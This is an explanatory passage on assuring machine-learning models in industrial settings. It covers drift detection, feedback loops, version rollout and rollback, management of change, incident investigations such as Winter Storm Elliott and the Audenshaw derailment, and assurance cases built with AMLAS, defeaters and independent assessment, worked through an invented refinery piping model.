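Drift is change over time in the data or the plant that makes earlier test results a poor guide. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes similar changes affecting a ship's camera system: wear degrades the images, a new port contains unfamiliar objects, and the crew starts relying on the automation in unexpected ways.

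### Counting verified errors

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the model's estimates with measurements. Suppose inspectors at the refinery verify 50 estimates a month and 2% are dangerously wrong, or one a month on average. Then a new crude oil raises the rate to 6%, or three a month.

A control chart sounds an alarm when the monthly count passes a limit, usually the mean plus three standard deviations:

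50 × 0.02 + 3 × √(50 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 1 + 3 × 0.99 = 3.97

Four errors in a month therefore trigger the alarm. At the 6% rate, a month has a 35% chance of four or more errors, so the average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.8 months. There is a 7% chance of no alarm in the first six months.

A cumulative-sum test also uses the evidence from months that fall just short of the limit. Each month the refinery updates a running total, which can't go below zero:

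new total = old total + errors this month − 2

The 2 subtracted each month is halfway between the one error expected before the change and the three expected after it. If the alarm is set at a total of 3, three months with three errors each will trigger it, though the control chart would not signal in any of those months.

Both methods sometimes give an alarm when nothing has changed. Suppose each alarm leads the refinery to measure 100 extra pipes at USD 500 each.

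| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Cost of false alarms per year | Average delay after the rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors in a month | 13 months | USD 47,000 | 1.7 months |
| 4 or more | 4.7 years | USD 10,700 | 2.8 months |
| 5 or more | 26 years | USD 1,900 | 5.6 months |
| Cumulative sum reaches 3 | 14 years | USD 3,600 | 3.4 months |

The model makes about 250 estimates a month, so at the 6% rate each month of delay adds ten dangerous estimates. Switching from the cumulative sum to the strictest control chart would prevent about 17 of them each time the error rate really rose. If that happened once in five years, preventing each dangerous estimate would cost about USD 13,000. That seems worth paying for pipes carrying hot hydrocarbon, but probably not for pipes carrying cooling water.

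Late measurements can cause a much longer delay than either rule does. If inspectors verify an estimate a year after the model makes it, the 3.4 months become more than 15. The refinery can avoid this for wall thickness by measuring a random sample of pipes within days of the estimate. It can't do so for a predicted corrosion rate, because checking one takes years of readings.

### Detecting drift without measurements

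Some outcomes are unavoidably late. Banks may learn that a payment was fraudulent only 30 to 180 days afterwards, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Until then, software can compare new inputs with old ones, but it cannot detect whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the new crude contains an acid that nobody records, the piping model's inputs will look normal while its errors grow.

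*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested monitors in a simulated mental-health application. The share of the model's positive results that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that used outcomes responded soon after the decline when they arrived immediately. It never responded when they arrived a month late, though this is less surprising given that the simulation lasted only about a month.

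The opposite problem is an alarm about a harmless change. *Label-Free Detection* cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models, in which every test for changed data was statistically significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a test can detect a difference far too small to affect a decision.

With too little data, random variation can look like drift. The population stability index, a common measure, sorts an input's values into bands and compares the share in each band with the share in the reference data:

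index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Companies often set the alarm at an index of 0.2. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested this rule on census data with 14 inputs and no drift. The rule gave an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than one with 250. Sample size explains most of this. With ten bands and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the number of records, which is 0.18 for 50 records. The refinery's 250 monthly estimates would give about 0.04, so it could use the index monthly but not daily.

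One drift detector, MMD, rarely gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced. Singh reports that stricter thresholds reduced false alarms from other detectors, but the paper's detailed tables show the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter thresholds.

*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds do not suit industrial data, which fluctuate constantly, and proposes thresholds that adapt to recent variation. These should reduce false alarms, but they may also adjust to a slowly failing sensor. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) instead adapts classical control charts to unlabelled data.

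*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that any single method has unknown blind spots. The refinery should use input monitoring as an early warning to decide where inspectors should measure. Only the measurements can show whether the estimates are still good enough.

### When the model's advice changes its own data

Inspectors will naturally spend more time on pipes that the model calls thin. Suppose it calls 100 of 1,000 pipes thin and 900 safe. Inspectors measure all 100 thin ones and find one dangerous overestimate. They also measure 100 of the safe ones, chosen at random, and find four. That makes five errors in 200 measurements, or 2.5%, but each measured "safe" pipe stands for nine. The estimate for the whole refinery is therefore

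(1 + 4 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 3.7%

If inspectors had measured only the pipes the model classified as thin, they would have reported an error rate of 1%. The next version of the model would also have learned from those pipes alone.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes a self-reinforcing version of this problem. Software sends police to a neighbourhood, they record the crimes they find there, and the software uses those records, which omit crimes elsewhere, to choose where to send them next.

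*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a similar effect at the image-sharing site. The model in use decided which images people saw, and therefore which responses the company could learn from. After several months, engineers could not train a better model on the latest data. They then showed randomly selected images for a small share of requests, and models trained on this much smaller dataset performed better. The statistical reason for random inspections at a refinery is the same, although they cost far more than a few poor recommendations.

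A correct warning can also look wrong afterwards. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts a patient will be readmitted, arranges extra care and so prevents the readmission. Similarly, if the refinery replaces a pipe because the model flags it as thin, the pipe never leaks, and someone who counts leaks might record a false alarm. The refinery can check whether the warning was correct by measuring the old pipe after removing it.

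### Introducing a new version

Suppose the developer retrains the piping model on new readings and offers version 3.3. The refinery can handle the change in six steps.

1. **Classify the change.** New wording on a screen, a different error margin, retraining and a new kind of input need different amounts of work. The refinery also checks whether the change is large enough to alter anyone's legal duties.
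2. **Find the claims it affects.** Retraining affects every claim about accuracy. A new screen leaves the model's accuracy alone but may affect how many errors the signing engineer catches.
3. **Rerun the tests for those claims.** The developer reports results for each important group of pipes as well as the average.
4. **Run both versions side by side.** The engineer sees and uses only version 3.2, while version 3.3 makes estimates that nobody acts on.
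5. **Approve or reject it.** The inspection manager decides, as the responsibility matrix requires.
6. **Keep a way back.** The refinery stores version 3.2 with its settings, software libraries and screen, and practises restoring it.

Running two versions side by side can reveal differences that their average error rates don't show. In six months, inspectors verify 300 estimates from each version. Suppose both versions are dangerously wrong on the same two pipes, and versions 3.2 and 3.3 are each wrong on four others that the other version gets right. Each has an error rate of 2%. But if version 3.3's four separate errors are all on the hottest pipes, the refinery has a good reason to keep the old version for those pipes until someone finds out why.

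This method works less well for direct control, because monitoring a new controller's outputs without applying them doesn't show how the plant would respond to its commands. Engineers therefore need a simulator and then a trial with tight limits.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly compares each new version with the previous one, using repeated tests, release records and rollback controls. But small losses of accuracy can be acceptable in each comparison and still add up to too much. If the refinery allows each version to be 0.05 mm less accurate than the last, ten releases can add 0.5 mm to the error. Each version therefore also has to meet the original requirement.

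Rolling back a model means restoring an earlier version and reviewing the decisions that relied on the faulty one. If version 3.3 turns out to be faulty after two months, about 500 inspection dates may depend on it, and the refinery has to find and reconsider them. Version 3.2 may also be unsuitable if the refinery replaced it because of a new crude oil. In that case, the refinery has to return to the stored fallback dates.

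### Changes in process plants and medical devices

Process plants already have a procedure called management of change. In the United States, the process safety rule requires this procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The employer must consider the change's technical basis, its effect on safety, its duration and who must authorise it, and must inform and train the people affected before start-up.

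The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification. A retrained model with the same inputs and outputs may look like a replacement in kind, but the refinery should not treat it as exempt, because it can make errors on different pipes than the old model did. The refinery could also ask, on its form for every plant change, whether the change affects data that a learned model uses. The model's owners would then learn of a switch of crude oil even if nobody in purchasing thought to tell them.

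The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

Management of change can handle unforeseen changes, but each one needs its own review. A plan approved in advance is faster but covers only the changes its writers foresaw. The refinery could pre-approve retraining on new readings from straight carbon-steel pipe, provided the retrained model meets fixed pass marks, and send every other change through management of change.

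Such a plan should limit the number of attempts. If each unfit version has a 5% chance of passing the test and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The real figure would probably be lower because versions of the same model usually resemble one another, but it would still be well above 5%. Testing the final version on new test pipes avoids the problem.

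### DNV's case for continuous assurance

In its position paper, DNV (2026) rejects one-time assessment. It argues that AI does not behave like a fixed, predictable component, because developers update models, data shift and operating conditions vary. DNV therefore recommends that companies monitor the whole system in real time, update the evidence regularly, and reconsider the risks and requirements.

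DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes a process in which a system change, a detected problem or new evidence would trigger a review of the claims it affects, while evidence for unaffected parts would stay in use. This is sensible for a new screen or sensor, but it saves less work after retraining, which can change every estimate the model makes.

A frozen model does not change when it receives another reading, so DNV (2023) overstated the case when it said that each new data point could invalidate a certificate normally valid for three to five years. DNV would also earn more regular income from a continuous service than from a certificate. But researchers outside DNV share the concern that fixed safety arguments can go out of date, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews several approaches developed for that reason.

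One objection to constant updating is that it weakens independent review. If an outside reviewer needs three weeks to examine a release and the developer makes 24 a year, one reviewer would need 72 weeks to examine one year's releases. The developer could automate the checks, and Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that block an update if it fails a written rule. But then the developer's own software produces the evidence, and the reviewer may examine little more than a dashboard. A reviewer who helps the same team all year may also find it harder to reject a release.

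The objection applies to constant updating more than to constant monitoring. The refinery can check the model's errors every month but accept a new version only twice a year, after an outside reviewer has examined it. If a monthly check reveals a serious problem, the refinery can suspend the model and use the fallback dates. This schedule sacrifices some accuracy and might not suit a business whose data change every day, but corrosion is usually slow enough for the refinery to wait.

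### What investigators have found

Detailed public investigations of learned systems in industry are scarce. Some of the better evidence comes from American electricity grids during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, forecast peak demand of 121,723 megawatts for 24 December, but the actual peak was 131,113 megawatts. According to PJM's review, the cold was outside the range of the mid-2019 to mid-2022 data used to train its forecasting models. It also arrived on a holiday weekend, when people normally use less electricity. PJM did not separate the effect of the cold from that of the holiday.

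The forecast error was 9,390 megawatts, but PJM had also lost about 47,000 megawatts of generation to unplanned outages. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body responsible for grid reliability (NERC), also points mainly to failed generators. Some grids in the southeast had to cut off customers, but PJM did not. The evidence therefore shows that a learned model failed outside its training conditions and made a difficult day harder, but was not the main cause of the difficulty.

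Training on only the last few years of data may have contributed. This is a common defence against drift, but it left out the 2014 polar vortex, which had set PJM's previous record for a sudden fall in temperature.

The Texas grid operator ERCOT had trouble with an update during the same storm. S&P Global (2023) reports that an upgrade to its main forecasting system, supplied by Itron, went live on 6 December and counted the effect of holidays twice. ERCOT discovered the error shortly before the storm and switched to other forecasts. Its General Electric backup system relied on a single weather provider and had larger errors than the Itron models would have had, according to an ERCOT forecaster. Demand on 22 December was 73,658 megawatts, against a forecast of 67,775.

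Itron denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had not had time to test the enhancements thoroughly. It is unclear from the public accounts who was right. The weather was also colder than forecast, so the backup cannot have caused the whole error. Still, the backup was less accurate just when ERCOT needed it. A longer side-by-side trial might have revealed the double counting before the upgrade went live.

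A freight train derailed on a bridge at Audenshaw, near Manchester, on 6 September 2024, after screws that held the rails in place had broken from fatigue. Nobody was injured, but Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) says the line stayed closed for about eight weeks. RAIB's *Report 10/2025 Audenshaw* (2025) found that cameras on an inspection train had photographed missing and raised screws nine days before the derailment. The image software reported missing rail clips, but Network Rail, which runs the track, had not configured it to look for screws.

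The software had replaced basic inspections on foot. RAIB did not conclude that a person would have prevented the accident, because some broken screws stay in place and look normal, and other manual inspections had missed the problem too. RAIB could not reconstruct much of the bridge's maintenance history because many records were missing. It describes the software as pattern matching and does not say that it learned from data, so the accident is evidence about automated inspection in general.

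The bridge also shows how a change in the plant can make earlier experience out of date. Freight traffic had grown more than tenfold since 2015. RAIB calculated that a screw would last roughly 20 to 40 years with one train a day, but only two to four years with ten. Network Rail had increased the frequency of inspections, but they could not reliably find broken screws.

Incident databases contain more cases but often do not establish whether a learned model was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 242* describes the death of a worker killed by a factory robot in India in 2021. It mentions a sensor fault and an unknown developer, but no learned model. The OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) describes the robot that injured an engineer in Texas in 2021 only as "likely AI-enabled or automated". It also says Tesla reportedly concealed the accident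 for two years.

Nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate from such lists. Five reports could mean five accidents if companies report all of them, or fifty if they report one in ten. Some of the five may also have nothing to do with learned models. A rate would also require knowing how many hours similar systems ran without an accident, which companies seldom publish.

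## Building and judging the assurance case

Without a reliable accident rate, a company has to rely on its own tests, records, reviews and safeguards to justify using a learned model. An assurance case is a written argument that connects this evidence to a claim about a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case if the claim is about safety. Such cases spread in Britain after Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil-platform disaster, which killed 167 people. NCC Group (2026) reports that most regulated sectors there now use them.

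*Systems and software engineering*, the ISO/IEC standard on the structure of assurance cases, requires a top-level claim, an argument for it, evidence and explicit assumptions. It "does not place requirements on the quality of the contents", so a case that complies with the standard can still be wrong.

### A written-out case for the piping model

Engineers often draw cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has its own *GSN Community Standard*. Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and circles contain solutions, GSN's name for evidence. A diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. In words, a short case for the invented refinery could look like this:

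| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Version 3.2; straight carbon-steel pipe; 0.6 mm margin; inspection within three years | |
| Assumption | The ultrasonic gauge is accurate to 0.2 mm | |
| Goal 1 | On at most 1.1% of these pipes does the wall thin below 6.0 mm before the next inspection | Goals 2 to 5 |
| Strategy | Consider each way an inspection date could be too late | |
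| Goal 2 | The model overestimates thickness by more than 1 mm on at most 2% of pipes | Two such errors on 320 randomly chosen pipes |
| Goal 3 | The signing engineer catches at least 47% of those errors | 36 of 60 seeded errors caught |
| Goal 4 | Pipes outside the operating domain get a fallback date | Software test with 200 such pipes |
| Goal 5 | No pipe loses more than 0.2 mm a year before its inspection | None (diamond) |

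The 1.1% is the 2% in Goal 2 multiplied by the 53% of errors that the engineer may miss.

Goal 5 has no support because all the tests concern the wall's current thickness, and the refinery expects a more corrosive crude oil in 2028. A pipe could leak even if the model estimated its thickness perfectly. Without support for Goal 5, the refinery has no grounds for Goal 1 either. The refinery could replace the rate of 0.2 mm a year with one that corrosion engineers can defend for the new crude. At 0.4 mm a year, a pipe whose estimated thickness range starts at 7.4 mm has 3.5 years left, so its next inspection would be due in 1.75 years instead of three.

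### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows developers how to build an assurance case while they build the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the written argument.

| Stage | Main output | For the piping model |
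|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety requirements for the component that contains the model | An estimate must not delay an inspection until the wall is too thin |
| Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones | The 2% limit, which must hold even if a thermocouple is 5 °C off |
| Data | Separate development, internal test and verification data, with a log of how the team collected them | Three sets of readings with no pipe in common |
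| Model learning | The chosen model, a development log and internal test results | Version 3.2 and the reasons for using a network |
| Verification | Results on data the developers have never seen, and a log of how the team kept them hidden | The test on 320 pipes |
| Deployment | A log of expected wrong outputs, and tests of the whole system | A test that each estimate reaches the right pipe |

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification reveals large errors on hot pipes, the developer may need more data or a different requirement. The developer must not see the verification data, because they could then correct the model for those particular pipes without reducing its errors on similar ones.

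Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to concentrate on difficult conditions, which is a good way to find failures. But a test full of difficult pipes cannot support the 2% figure in Goal 2, which applies to ordinary pipes in their usual proportions. The refinery therefore needs two hidden test sets: a random one to measure the error rate and a difficult one to find where the model fails.

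AMLAS leaves several important judgements to its users. The acceptable level of risk has to come from the safety analysis of the whole plant. The people who verify the model must be independent to a degree "proportionate to the criticality of the ML model", but AMLAS gives no formula for setting that degree. Hawkins and colleagues also leave some claims for the user to develop, such as that the test set-up resembles the real one.

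AMLAS is meant mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. That excludes controllers like Yokogawa's at Fadhili, which learned by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers that learn this way.

### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue for placing safeguards outside untrusted AI, also developed Assurance 2.0. Its main addition is a deliberate search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The team records each defeater in the case and then refutes it, changes the system or the claim, or accepts it as a residual doubt and explains why.

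Some defeaters concern the evidence. If the gauge used for the 320 test pipes read 0.4 mm too high, an estimate 0.7 mm above the reading would have passed the test despite being 1.1 mm above the true thickness. Inspectors may also have skipped test pipes that needed scaffolding, in which case the sample was not random.

Others concern the reasoning. In Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims should together guarantee the larger one wherever possible. A reviewer can check this for the piping case with a pipe that the model estimates at 7.0 mm. The lower end of its range is 6.4 mm, so the inspection is due in one year, which is half the remaining life. If the estimate is 0.9 mm too high, the wall is 6.1 mm thick today and will be 5.9 mm thick at the inspection, below the minimum. But a 0.9 mm error is not dangerous as Goal 2 defines it, so Goals 2 to 5 could all be true and Goal 1 false.

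The refinery can fix this by immediately measuring every pipe that the model estimates at less than 7.4 mm, and limiting the case to the others. Even if the model overestimates one of those by as much as 1 mm, the wall will not be thinner than 6.0 mm before the inspection. The refinery also has to recalculate the error rate for the remaining pipes, because the 2% rate applied to the whole group.

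Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision, though someone still has to judge what is credible. They also reject a single score for confidence in the case. A score calculated by multiplying the confidence in each claim would depend mostly on how finely the author divided the argument. If each of 20 independent claims is 95% certain, the chance that all of them are true is 36%. If the same argument were written as five independent claims, each also rated 95% certain, the result would be 77%.

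### DNV-RP-0671 and shared responsibility

DNV published its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 in 2023. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* lists the practice's six principles: focus on stakeholders, argue from evidence, treat the AI as part of a system, use risk to decide what needs assurance, divide the work into modules, and cover the whole life cycle.

Under the practice, a company works out its own technical requirements rather than following one fixed list. It starts with who has an interest in the system and which laws and standards apply. At the refinery, workers want the pipes not to leak, which leads to Goal 1 and then to requirements for the developer, the integrator and the inspection department. The signing engineer does not want to be ranked by speed, so another requirement limits who can see the times in the decision log. A generic list for thickness models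 would probably omit that requirement.

DNV uses modular assurance cases to handle shared responsibility. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes a DNV project that tried to write one assurance case for an autonomous ferry. The argument needed too many parts with too many connections, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other every detail. The project therefore divided the case into modules, each with a contract that states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about everything else.

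McGeorge and Glomsrud then ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions are true, and whether one party's guarantee could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. The second question is particularly useful for the refinery. Suppose the developer guarantees its error rate on the assumption that temperatures are accurate to within 5 °C, but the integrator guarantees them only to within 10 °C. Both companies could have sound evidence for their own modules, but that evidence would not support the error rate for the combined system. The integrator could fit better thermocouples, or the developer could repeat its tests with larger temperature errors.

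McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid using safety integrity levels to decide how much evidence is enough. They argue that technology changes too fast for past experience to justify such levels, so assessors should judge directly whether the evidence is strong and objective. This avoids treating an old rule as proof, but assessors may disagree about what counts as strong, so the refinery should keep a numerical risk target. It also needs separate evidence that the signing engineer has enough time, because DNV's practice does not cover organisations' management systems and work processes.

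### Aviation's learning assurance

EASA calls its process for learned models "learning assurance." The developer sets requirements for the model and its data, trains the model, and verifies it. The developer then converts the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft and verifies that too. Finally, someone independent checks the data and the learning process.

The second verification matters because conversion can change the outputs. If an engineer shrinks a network by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, the software rounds each weight to one of only 256 values, and the converted network may miss a runway that the original barely recognised. AMLAS covers such problems in its deployment stage, but EASA treats the converted model as a separate item to verify.

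EASA also asks developers to state how far performance on the training data will carry over to new data. For large networks, mathematical bounds on this are often too loose to be useful, so the developer and EASA have to agree on what other evidence is acceptable. EASA scales its objectives to the application, whereas users of AMLAS have to argue for themselves how much evidence is proportionate.

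ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint project of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, to fit learned models into the existing aviation standards for systems, software and hardware. Its drafts cover models that developers train before use and then freeze. The drafts require a precise description of the trained model, so that the engineers who implement it on the aircraft can show that their version matches the description.

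EASA's 2024 paper is guidance. The agency began consulting on more detailed specifications in November 2025, when ED-324/ARP6983 was still a draft. Without final texts, a manufacturer has to agree on its approach with the authority for each project.

### Questions that expose a weak case

For each piece of evidence, an assessor can ask whether a bad result would have led the developer to withdraw the claim. The piping developer might include a quality-management certificate or an average error of 0.3 mm, but neither gives much support to Goal 2. Losing the certificate would not make anyone withdraw the goal, and the average could stay at 0.3 mm while the number of errors above 1 mm doubled.

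The assessor should also ask when the developer finalized the test set. Suppose the developer first tested 340 pipes and found nine dangerous errors, or 2.6%. It then excluded 20 pipes "with rough surfaces", which accounted for seven of the errors. That left two errors on 320 pipes, or 0.6%, which is the result given in the assurance case. Excluding rough pipes may be reasonable if the refinery's software also rejects them, but the developer then needs a new test, because it chose the rule after seeing which pipes failed.

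Safeguards can fail for the same reason as the model, even when each safeguard has its own test result. In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) warn that poor data can mislead both the software and the person supervising it. In the piping case, the engineer compares each estimate with the last ultrasonic reading, which is also an input to the model. If that reading is too high, the two will agree and the comparison will not reveal the error. The 60 seeded errors changed only the estimates, so the catch rate does not apply to faults in the readings.

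Finally, the assessor can ask to see the last estimate the signing engineer rejected and what happened next. If the system booked the maintenance date anyway, the review was only advisory. If the engineer has never rejected an estimate, this could mean that the model is very good or that nobody is checking its estimates.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to prove a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argues that engineers find more problems when they try to show that a system is unsafe.

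The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire after mid-air refuelling over Afghanistan in September 2006. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, the Ministry of Defence had managed the work, and QinetiQ had been the independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after some 30 years of service. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

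The review is strong evidence that an organisation can produce a safety case without learning much about safety. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because so much of the case it examined was unfinished or careless. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who run the system write them, and rename them "risk cases" to encourage a more questioning attitude.

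Defenders also reply that bias affects checklists and test plans too, and that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Searching for defeaters answers Leveson more directly, though a team can undermine this by listing only objections that are easy to refute. An assessor should ask which defeaters changed the design or the claim, as the 7.0 mm pipe did in the piping case. If no defeater changed either, the team probably did not search very hard.

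### Evidence that assurance cases improve safety

There seems to be no controlled trial that compares accidents with and without assurance cases. Britain's offshore industry is a poor natural experiment because the country also changed the regulator and many of the rules after Piper Alpha, so any fall in accidents could have several causes. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a consensus among researchers in favour of assurance cases for AI, but that consensus doesn't show that they reduce accidents.

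The evidence on certification is somewhat better. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict certification programme called SUBSAFE. It has since lost one more, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. Submarine design and training also improved, so the programme may not explain all of the improvement.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces with safety management certified under the OHSAS 18001 standard. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but the researchers estimated that certification itself also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. That is encouraging, though the standard covers how a company manages safety, not whether a model's estimates are right.

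Published trials of assurance cases on industrial AI have so far tested whether people can write and discuss them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full AMLAS case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, but the system ran in a simulator. The process required 34 items, which is a lot of work for one component.

Nuclear regulators have run several exercises on the use of AI. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reports on discussions with nuclear companies about two uses of AI to analyse images. ONR and its partners found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, though this finding was not an approval. ONR notes that operational uses of AI in nuclear installations are still few. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes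 an international group that wrote a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time.

An earlier British pilot is closer to the piping example because it considered using AI to judge whether structures were still sound. According to *Operations Engineer*, the group thought it would be hard to establish how conservative the AI's output was. An engineer using conventional methods can assume fast corrosion and thin walls, but a network's best estimate doesn't include such conservative assumptions. The refinery has to add a safety allowance separately, through the 0.6 mm margin and the three-year limit.

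### Assurance cases written by AI

Large assurance cases take months to write. Maksimov and colleagues reported in 2019 that a case for an air traffic control system could exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents. Language models are attractive for this work because there is so much of it, and Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) lists writing safety cases among the possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry.

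In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific evidence behind such proposals. They concluded that much remained to be demonstrated before language models could be considered fit for either task. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models do not make up for the lack of tests, identified in the paper, that measure whether engineers make better decisions with a model's help.

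In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) raises the possibility that people write good cases because they struggle with them. An engineer who has to explain why Goal 1 follows from the other goals may find the problem with the 7.0 mm pipe. If a model writes a fluent explanation in ten seconds, the engineer may never do the calculation.

Using AI to challenge an assurance case looks safer than using it to write one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tested an early version of this idea. If the model proposes a poor defeater, an engineer loses a few minutes rejecting it, whereas a false argument may persuade someone to approve an unsafe use. However, engineers may stop looking for defeaters once the model has finished. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out that even systematic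 methods cannot guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater.

The refinery could measure how useful such a model is by planting 20 known flaws in old cases and counting how many the model finds and how many false objections it raises. It should compare the results with those of engineers given the same amount of time.

### When the supplier pays the assessor

Assessors who depend on a supplier for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. The notified bodies that assess machinery in the EU are in this position, because manufacturers choose and pay them.

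The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

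The experiment made the changes together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the source of payment. It is also easier to repeat a pollution measurement than to check an assessor's opinion of an argument. Assessors paid by the customer can fail too. QinetiQ worked for the Ministry of Defence on the Nimrod, not for BAE Systems, and Haddon-Cave still found that it had failed as an independent adviser.

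Someone who helped to write a case should not decide whether to accept it. ONR follows this rule by giving later regulatory decisions to a team independent of the staff who discussed AI with companies in its trial. Companies that sell both advice and assessment, as DNV does, need a similar separation.

An independent assessor also needs access to the developer's information, but the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything an assessment requires. The refinery should therefore agree the terms of access in its contract with the developer. It should then choose the assessor and pay a fixed fee, whatever the verdict. The assessor should be able to report directly to the signing engineer and to pick 20 of the 320 test pipes at random for inspectors to measure again with a different gauge. These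 repeat measurements would cost USD 10,000, at USD 500 a pipe, and could reveal a faulty gauge or results altered by the developer.
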